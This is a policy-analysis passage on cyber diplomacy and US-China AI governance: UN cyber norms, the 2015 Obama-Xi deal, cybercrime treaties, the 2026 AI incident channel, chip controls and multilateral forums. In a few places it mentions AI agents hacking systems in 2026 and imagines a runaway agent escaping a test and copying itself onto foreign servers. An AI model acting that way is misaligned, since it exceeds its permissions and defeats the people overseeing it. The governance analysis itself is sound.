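The Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda. Delegates also disagreed about who should appoint the leaders of its two thematic groups. At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, they adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed that Australia and Egypt would lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and that Malaysia and the Netherlands would lead the group on building countries' capacity to protect it. The groups were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

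Old disagreements came back in July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those that called ransomware the most acute threat. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) gives more weight to the use of ICTs to undermine sovereignty and interfere in a country's internal affairs, a description that can easily cover foreign news and political speech. These views of the threat differ in much the same way as American and Chinese ideas of AI safety.

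The private owners of the technology had more difficulty joining the talks. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single government could block an organisation without giving a reason. Many of those excluded run networks or investigate attacks, so the diplomats were discussing these systems without many of the people who operate them.

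By early December the forum had held talks and done some administrative work, but it had produced no new norm or limit. It decides by consensus, so any member can in practice block one. EU Cyber Direct thinks the forum should be judged on more routine work, such as turning the directory of contacts into something officials can use in a crisis. That seems fair for a first year. Because the forum is permanent, delegates no longer have to argue every few years about whether to have one, and its five-year cycle gives them fixed dates to ask what governments have done.

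### The Obama-Xi agreement

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying on each other's governments and armed forces, which neither country intended to stop.

The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial espionage, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama used emergency powers to authorise sanctions for serious cyberattacks. By late August, newspapers reported that officials had begun preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show the United States was more than "mildly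 upset".

Break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell between 2014 and 2016. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

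FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is more cautious about the agreement's role, noting that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It lists several possible causes, including American pressure, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and Xi's efforts to centralise military hacking and stop officials from using state resources for private gain.

FireEye's own numbers leave room for the agreement to have had some effect. If the count of break-ins fell from 70 to 5, it had fallen by 30, or 46% of the total drop, by July 2015. That is about two a month, compared with 3.5 a month over the next ten months. FireEye noticed that some of this later drop came just before Xi's visit, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, so the threat of sanctions may have mattered as much as the agreement itself. Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that their methods worked, according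 to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The data can't separate the effect of their prosecutions from that of Xi's reforms, which happened at the same time.

The chart also didn't measure exactly what the presidents had banned. It counted break-ins of every kind, and only those FireEye could see, so a group that became stealthier would look like one that had stopped. Lawfare noted that the same report described recent intrusions at semiconductor and other high-technology firms. In Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), a FireEye analyst said that hackers were still packaging up data, normally the last step before stealing it, but that the company hadn't seen them take it. Even a confirmed theft could be ambiguous. Navigation software, for example, is useful to both an airline supplier and an air force, and the ban covered stealing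 it for the supplier but not for the air force.

Compliance got worse later. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men with working for China's Ministry of State Security in a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers. The deputy attorney general said this violated the 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the promise, and new penalties were less of a threat. A private security company had exposed the Chinese military's hackers in 2013, and American prosecutors had charged them in 2014. By 2018, Chinese intelligence officers had taken over much of the military's hacking, which may help explain why the hackers that year were better at hiding.

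For two or three years, though, this promise seems to have been the most effective restraint in cyber diplomacy. The threat behind it depended on security framing, because Obama's sanctions rested on a declared national emergency. But the promise itself worked by treating one activity as unfair business rather than as part of the security contest.

### Did states keep the UN norms?

The group that wrote the norm against attacking infrastructure included a Russian expert. The norm was broken about five months later, in December 2015, when hackers cut the electricity to some 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and over NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, the same month the UN talks collapsed, and did around $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denies responsibility.

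Other governments have tested the norm's limits. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had infiltrated power, water and transport networks so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. In 2019 the *New York Times* had reported that the United States was putting code into Russia's power grid for a similar purpose. Neither case clearly breaks the norm, which concerns damage and is unclear about preparations to cause it.

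Security framing probably affected the text of the norms more than it affected states' behaviour. Voluntary norms with no penalties are easy to break under any framing, and Russia would probably have attacked Ukraine's grid even if a telecommunications agency had written the text. But security framing brought the interests of armed forces and intelligence services into the drafting, and both wanted to keep their options open. That would explain why the norms are strongest on helping others and most heavily qualified on attacks.

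The norms still have some value because they give governments agreed language for accusing an attacker and make it harder to claim that no rules apply. But accusations have rarely had serious consequences, and a state that expects only a joint statement in response has little reason to hold back.

### Treating the problem as crime

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, avoids most of these disputes because it deals with criminals. A prosecutor can ask for a suspect's data without anyone deciding whether the crime was an act of war. Members must outlaw acts such as illegal access and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and run a 24-hour contact point. About 80 countries have joined.

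Russia and China stayed out of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia particularly disliked a clause that lets police obtain data stored abroad with the consent of someone legally entitled to release it, because it considered this a breach of sovereignty. In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly, by 79 votes to 60, to start work on a UN treaty. The assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 countries have ratified it.

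Much of the UN text resembles the Budapest Convention, but it goes further by requiring countries to help each other gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involved hacking. This alarmed human-rights groups and technology companies. A government that sets such a sentence for criticizing its leader could ask other countries for a dissident's messages. Security researchers also feared prosecution for probing systems without permission. The treaty's supporters answer that many developing countries had no legal way to get evidence from abroad. They also point out that a country can refuse a request it thinks is politically motivated, but the strength of that safeguard depends heavily on which country receives the request.

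Framing the issue as crime therefore moves the political argument to what counts as a crime, which the United States and China disagree about as much as they do about safety.

### The people who answer the telephone

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help organisations contain attacks and repair the damage. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after a self-copying program had disabled much of the early internet. Many teams now belong to FIRST, a worldwide association founded in 1990, and exchange warnings, technical details and contacts. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea have met regularly even when their governments were on bad terms.

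These teams seem to cooperate better than defence ministries, but they have an easier job. A Chinese and a Japanese engineer both want to remove the same criminal's software from their networks, whereas two military cyber commands are each other's targets. So the difference may come from the task more than from the people or the framing. Defence officials can also cooperate when they share a practical problem, as the American and Soviet navies did over incidents at sea. And the Pentagon's research agency paid for that first response team, so a security budget needn't ruin technical work.

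Rivalry eventually disrupted the technical networks too. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and all its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2022 Russia had arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang after American requests, but the invasion weeks later ended almost all such police cooperation. Technical and police channels are more durable than summits, but they need some protection from sanctions, which governments have to arrange before a crisis.

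### What carries over to AI

*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws lessons for military AI from the cyber norms, including lessons about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. For AI in general, the most useful lesson may come from comparing the eleven norms with the 2015 Obama-Xi promise. The norms covered almost everything but carried no penalty for violations, while the promise was backed by a credible threat and covered one activity that private companies could partly observe. An AI agreement modeled on the 2015 promise might ban a single act, such as using AI agents to attack hospitals, and state in advance what would follow a breach.

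AI would also benefit from its own version of the response teams, in which testing institutes and companies warn each other when a model behaves dangerously. The FIRST suspensions suggest that export controls would get in the way. These controls already cover much of advanced AI, so an American engineer might need legal advice before telling a Chinese counterpart how a safeguard failed. Governments would have to exempt such warnings explicitly.

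The comparison with cyber diplomacy is too pessimistic in other respects. A small team with ordinary computers can build hacking tools, so there is almost nothing to inspect, whereas inspectors could count the chips used to train the most advanced AI models. Governments also won't give up secret hacking because they gain something from it nearly every day, but no government gains from losing control of its own model. For loss of control, two response teams facing the same malicious program are a better comparison than two military commands.

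The comparison with cyber diplomacy is too optimistic, because AI negotiators have less time. States took 17 years to get from Russia's resolution to the eleven norms, and another ten to agree on a permanent forum. If AI negotiations take as long, the rules will cover systems that no longer exist.

The cyber norms already cover some uses of AI. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that governments can deal with AI under the existing framework, without a new mandate, because the framework concerns behaviour and intent. This works when an officer uses a model to break into a power station, but works badly when an AI agent does so on its own. EU Cyber Direct notes that autonomy strains norms written for human-directed conduct. The 2015 text depends on what a state did "knowingly" or "intentionally", and a government could truthfully say that it neither knew about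 the agent's break-in nor intended it. The norm on answering requests for help is a better starting point, because under it states should already help stop malicious activity that comes from their territory, whoever is behind it. Negotiators would need to remove the word "malicious", so that a country has to help shut down a runaway agent before anyone has settled who was at fault.

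## What happened when Washington and Beijing discussed AI as a security matter?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which makes it a practical question how a government should report a runaway agent. By then, their officials had discussed AI on and off for more than two years. These talks are more direct evidence of the effects of security framing than nuclear or cyber history, because they concern AI itself and involve the two countries that people usually mean when they talk about an AI race.

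| Where and when | Who met | What they announced about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI, which China alone announced at first |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
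| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government published its own account, and neither named a date for a second round. No second round took place before Biden left office.

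Security and foreign-policy officials ran the Geneva talks, but the talks produced less than any of the later meetings. They lasted one day, in an American election year, so they are a weak test of security-led diplomacy. The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN that year, where each co-sponsored the other's non-binding resolution on civilian AI.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (American account, quoted by Lonergan). Both governments published this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about their own arsenals in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to do the same.

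The Lima statement changed China's public position but probably not its behaviour, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also doesn't address the more likely danger that a president would make the decision, but base it on an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command software to see how much its commanders rely on AI.

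### The trade negotiators take over

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The United States did not announce it at the same time, perhaps because it had not decided what it wanted from the talks. China had an extra reason to publicise them, since formal talks make China look like America's equal in AI.

The US Treasury then took charge of the American side. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. According to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the top item on their agenda was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. Washington also wanted China to supply more rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, and AI was a third subject.

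At this meeting, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national-security incidents. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, argued that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any other cross-border activity. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

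Economic officials negotiated a channel for national-security incidents. The Treasury's involvement makes some sense because it already enforces sanctions and reviews foreign investment for security risks, and Trump's June order gave it a leading role in the secure deployment of advanced models. But He Lifeng commands neither China's armed forces nor its intelligence services, which are the most likely to cause or investigate a serious incident.

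Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet late that night, after Kelly and colleagues had written that there was no formal AI agreement. They were still right in a narrow sense, because the two governments issued matching announcements instead of signing a common text.

### One agreement, two texts

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council announcements together. The two texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording, but they differ in a few places.

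| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

The difference between "SI" and "AI" should not matter legally, but it illustrates how the two governments report what they have agreed. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The State Council still wrote "AI" the next day. In November the Chinese state news agency used "AI" when it reported Xi's words and "super intelligence" when it reported Trump's. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use their preferred term. Even so, Washington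 announced a shared commitment that Beijing did not put into practice. That mismatch was visible within a day, but the two governments might not discover a disagreement about what counts as a serious incident until one happened.

The Chinese embassy's account of the summit, which Lonergan also quotes, adds that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Trump was more guarded, saying at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

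### Who would answer the call?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

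Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test on a Saturday and began copying itself onto servers in China. The warning would have to get through several stages:

1. The company notices and decides to tell Washington.
2. American officials decide that the case is serious enough to report, although this means admitting that an American company has lost control of its system.
3. They reach someone in China who can get the servers disconnected, which is unlikely to be a trade negotiator.
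4. They pass on enough technical detail to be useful without breaking American export-control law.
5. The Chinese officials believe them, and don't treat the warning as cover for a deliberate attack.

The channel directly helps only with the third stage, and only once each government has named people who are on duty at weekends. The fifth stage depends on experience. Officials who have exchanged minor warnings for a year would have some basis for judging a major one, so there is a good case for setting the threshold for warnings low at first.

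China has also refused to use such channels when relations were bad. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments seem aware of the problem. In September 2026 they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI channel run by engineers might survive a political quarrel better than one between defence ministers, as the computer emergency response teams have survived earlier ones. But a channel attached to trade talks could easily become a bargaining chip.

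### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the promised exchange as a separate meeting. In October they did not seem to agree even on whether the dialogue had begun. The commerce ministry had counted the September talks as the first round, so Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the "next round" would be in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not say that it had already taken place and suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reported.

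Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two countries would keep competing on AI.

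Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted an hour. The two leaders also discussed trade, farm exports and Taiwan, which left little time for methods of testing models.

Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for the technology, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports both remarks and adds that Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The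 two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua did not report a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel.

If technical experts met that month, neither leader mentioned it in these accounts. Counting the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange would be generous. Bessent had linked the conversation to the dialogue, but the most useful item on his list was a comparison of testing methods, and none of the accounts of Shenzhen describes one.

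### A promise about military decisions

The next day, Bessent made the most important claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would require a person to be involved each time a drone chose a target, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. The word "involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer with two seconds to approve a list of targets. American policy on autonomous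 weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person must approve each shot. So the broad version would be a real change for the Pentagon, while the narrow one would change hardly anything.

Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing on military decisions. A Chinese diplomat could later truthfully say that Xi never promised more than that. In Lima in 2024, both governments published the same commitment, so that statement is firmer, though narrower.

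The same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin. The three declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. They announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. These leaders would not set limits on nuclear weapons, which their governments have decades of experience in counting, so it is unsurprising that they set no verifiable limits on AI.

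### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures and that judging them as arms control would be a mistake. They don't restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

Lonergan thinks both governments face a trade-off. AI could improve their intelligence analysis, targeting and command systems, so neither wants to give up much. But both also worry about AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. Confidence-building measures let them address that worry while keeping the advantages. That probably explains why officials who also want to win the AI race could accept the channel, just as the superpowers could accept hotlines while their arsenals grew.

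The scale from talks to compliance is a better standard than the one implied by headlines about an AI deal. On that scale, the two governments have held talks and promised a confidence-building measure, but they have not yet shown that a working version exists. A hotline reduces opacity only when both sides know when to use it, and by mid-November the governments had not publicly disclosed the threshold for using it or the contacts. They may have settled these details in private, which would be enough for the officials involved but would not reassure other countries.

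The claim about military decisions doesn't fit so well into the category in Lonergan's essay, which appeared on 6 November, two weeks before Bessent's interview. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions limits what armed forces may do, so it has the form of arms control. But it includes no way to check compliance, which would be very hard because the same drone can operate with or without a person's approval depending on its software. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little such a promise is worth if one side decides to cheat.

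Of the three kinds of trust, the talks did most for the first, belief in the other side's intentions, and much of that was personal. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Leaders can't bind their successors, so this trust depends on both men staying in office. The talks have not visibly improved either country's ability to check the other's conduct. The incident channel could eventually become an institution that both countries trust, but only if officials use it.

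### The chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls mainly restricted shipments to China, so Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

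The rule is meant to close that route. Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed". He justified keeping China behind on security grounds, saying the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The rule came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The scandal probably made leniency on chips harder to defend in Washington, although officials are unlikely to have written such a rule in a few days.

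The effect on Chinese laboratories could be large. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading one, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas chips entirely. This estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case, since some data centres may get licences and others may evade the rule. Moonshot also has an interest in how people see the controls, though it is unclear whether exaggeration would help it.

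In accounts of the Shenzhen talks, Beijing's response was quiet. Xinhua reported no complaint about chips, and Xi asked only that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade, a phrase that can cover chips without naming them. Beijing is also gradually reducing its need for American chips. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, but there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were building their own, though he thought they were many years behind.

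The timing was not unusual. American governments have tightened chip controls close to each important step in AI diplomacy with China.

| American measure | AI diplomacy at the time | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: broader controls on AI chips | A month later, Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | New controls on graphite exports within days, and protests in Geneva the next year |
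| December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 more organisations | Two weeks after the Lima statement | A ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, announced the next day |
| November 2026: licences for remote access | Three days before the Shenzhen meeting | The meeting goes ahead |

These cases count against the strongest version of the spiral argument, that restrictions make cooperation impossible. China retaliated over trade in 2023 and 2024, but it did not withdraw from the planned talks or the Lima statement. Three cases are too few to show how much further the talks would have gone without the controls. A government that expects new restrictions within weeks of any agreement has little reason to offer something valuable, which may partly explain why every agreement so far has required little of either side.

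Bessent insisted that keeping people involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a promise each side wants to keep anyway, but less so for anything more ambitious. If Washington proposed inspections of large data centres, Chinese officials would suspect that the Americans wanted to find out which chips the centres used and where those chips came from.

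The chip rule could also make China's AI programme harder to observe. A Chinese laboratory that rents American chips in Malaysia, for example, leaves records with a foreign company, and Washington can ask that company how much computing power the laboratory is using. If the laboratory trains its next model on Chinese chips at home, Washington loses that source of information. The rule may still benefit the United States overall if it slows Chinese development enough, but it works against the transparency that Bessent gave as the reason for the dialogue.

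His view that an American lead is the best defence also resembles Washington's confidence in its nuclear lead in 1946. Washington will feel less need for a deal if the controls work. If they fail and China builds good enough chips, both governments may have more reason to negotiate, but American officials will have less to bargain with.

### Why did the talks open in 2026?

China announced the dialogue in May, so the AI incidents of the summer of 2026 came too late to have started the talks. The release of Mythos in April fits that date better. The incidents do help explain what was new in September, a channel for reporting incidents. By then the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents was public, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules, so a government would naturally propose such a channel.

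The trade truce explains the form of the talks better than fear of AI does. Trade negotiators held the first AI dialogue within their own consultations, and the September summit also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Both presidents wanted results to announce, and an incident channel is a much smaller concession than a tariff cut. The openings of 2023–24 and 2026 both came during a general improvement in relations, under American presidents who talked about China in very different ways. Still, the truce began in autumn 2025 without an AI dialogue, so something else must have put AI on the agenda in 2026.

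The presidents' personal interest probably mattered too. The main announcements all came around their meetings, and Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject. Analysts thought Trump went to Shenzhen to improve his standing after the Republicans lost control of Congress earlier that month. That motive may explain the warm language in November, but the dialogue and the channel were set up six weeks before the election. Trump likes deals with Xi but dislikes regulation, which has also kept the agreements thin.

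Security framing is the weakest explanation for the timing. American officials had described AI as a matter of national security for years, including from January 2025 to spring 2026, when the two governments held no comparable talks, so that framing can't explain the change. Security officials also ran the Geneva talks, which produced no results, while economic officials negotiated the channel.

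The security framing shaped what Washington and Beijing discussed. Nuclear launches, military decisions and dangerous incidents are all security matters, and the two sides agreed on them more easily than on chips. All three endanger both countries, so these agreements support the narrower claim that macrosecuritisation helps rivals agree. The chip rule, from the same week, is an example of national securitisation, and it is the only one of the autumn's measures backed by licences and legal penalties.

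Most likely, new AI capabilities alarmed both governments in the spring, the trade talks gave them somewhere to discuss the issue, and the summer's incidents gave them something to propose. Events over the winter should show whether this is right. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, fear of the technology must be a major reason for the dialogue. If Beijing suspends the dialogue, as it did with the arms-control talks in 2024, then AI was mainly a welcome addition to a trade deal. The dialogue could also continue formally while nobody tests the channel, which outsiders would find hard to tell from success until the first serious incident.

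## What is gained and lost by choosing security-led or multilateral governance?

The US-China incident channel includes only those two countries. If an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a bank in Barbados, nothing in the channel's published terms would require either government to tell the Barbadians. Under multilateral governance, in which many states make rules on common terms, Barbados would at least have a say. But it might wait years for a rule, and the rule might not bind the countries that build the agents.

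Governance is security-led when governments choose their partners, and decide what to share with them, mainly on national-security grounds. The partners may be allies who test models in secret, or rivals who want to avoid a war. Much AI diplomacy fits neither the security-led nor the multilateral model. The AI summits, the network of AI safety institutes and the Paris Call of November 2026 are voluntary coalitions where governments, and sometimes companies, make promises without accepting legal duties.

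### Speed

| Process | Start | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licences for remote use of AI chips | Rule issued, 16 November 2026 | In force, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |
| US-China incident channel | American proposal, 20 September 2026 | Matching announcements, 25 September 2026 | 5 days |
| Scientific report for the AI summits | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | 6 months |
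| UN scientific panel on AI | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Agreement to discuss them, November 2013 | Decision to develop rules, November 2026 | 13 years |

The top two rows exaggerate the advantage of security-led governance. Officials must have worked on the chip rule for more than three days, and announcing a channel does not mean it is working yet. Quick arrangements can also end quickly, as when China suspended nuclear talks in 2024.

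The two scientific reports are a fairer comparison, because they are similar and Yoshua Bengio led or co-led both. Governments at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, asked for a report on AI safety, and Bengio's group finished an interim version in six months. The UN report grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. According to Onmanorama (2026), the General Assembly did not create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI until August 2025, after governments had negotiated its terms.

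The extra 15 months gave the UN panel a mandate from nearly every country. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), that year's edition of the Bletchley report, had advisers named by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. That is a respectable number, but it leaves out most countries.

Delays can leave multilateral assessments of AI out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel tries to fill the gap with short briefs on particular subjects. Its first full report is due in 2027 and should inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says the Dialogue will meet in New York in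 May 2027.

### Membership and legitimacy

The AI summits and the Paris Call show how hard it is to get both leading powers to sign anything specific.

| Text | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks from advanced AI need international cooperation |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Shared intentions on safety, innovation and inclusion |
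| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Common testing, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms |

The Paris Call is the most detailed of the five and the only one that neither power signed. But it came out just before the presidents met in Shenzhen, so both governments may not have wanted to commit themselves yet.

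The UN has reached many more countries. Its first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, brought together governments, companies, researchers and civil society (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because every UN member had a chance to discuss the General Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions. But the number is close to that of a UN advisory body, which found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

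Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. How much that legitimacy matters depends on the risk. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep people in charge of launching them gains little from the consent of a country without them, such as Barbados. But a runaway AI agent could copy itself onto servers in almost any country, and somebody there would have to shut it down. Governments are more likely to help if they had a part in writing the shutdown procedure.

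The United States does not accept the UN's claim. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Two American scientists still serve on the panel, alongside two from China and one from Russia, because members act in a personal capacity. This lets scientists from rival countries keep working together while their governments disagree, but it also means that no government has to accept their findings.

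Not everyone sees a UN forum as neutral. China has repeatedly called for the UN to play a central role in AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a new global AI organisation based in Shanghai. When the United States takes part less, China gains more influence over the agenda, and American officials can more easily dismiss the result as Chinese.

### Openness and technical depth

Security agencies can learn more about dangerous models than the UN can, but they tell fewer people. The UN panel publishes its findings and has members from every region, but it can't require a company to hand over a model. It summarises other people's research, and its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models.

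The AI safety institutes fall between these two. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published a report. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise that the wider network also ran in 2024, using testing software from Britain and Singapore. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the most technically capable of the coalitions, but because China is not a member, it has no direct access to Chinese models that developers keep private.

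The Paris Call would make more of this work public. Its signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Each government presumably decides what is sensitive, and it would probably first withhold results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are the results other countries most need. A government could sometimes publish the conclusion without the method, such as by warning that a model can break into a certain kind of water-pump controller without explaining how.

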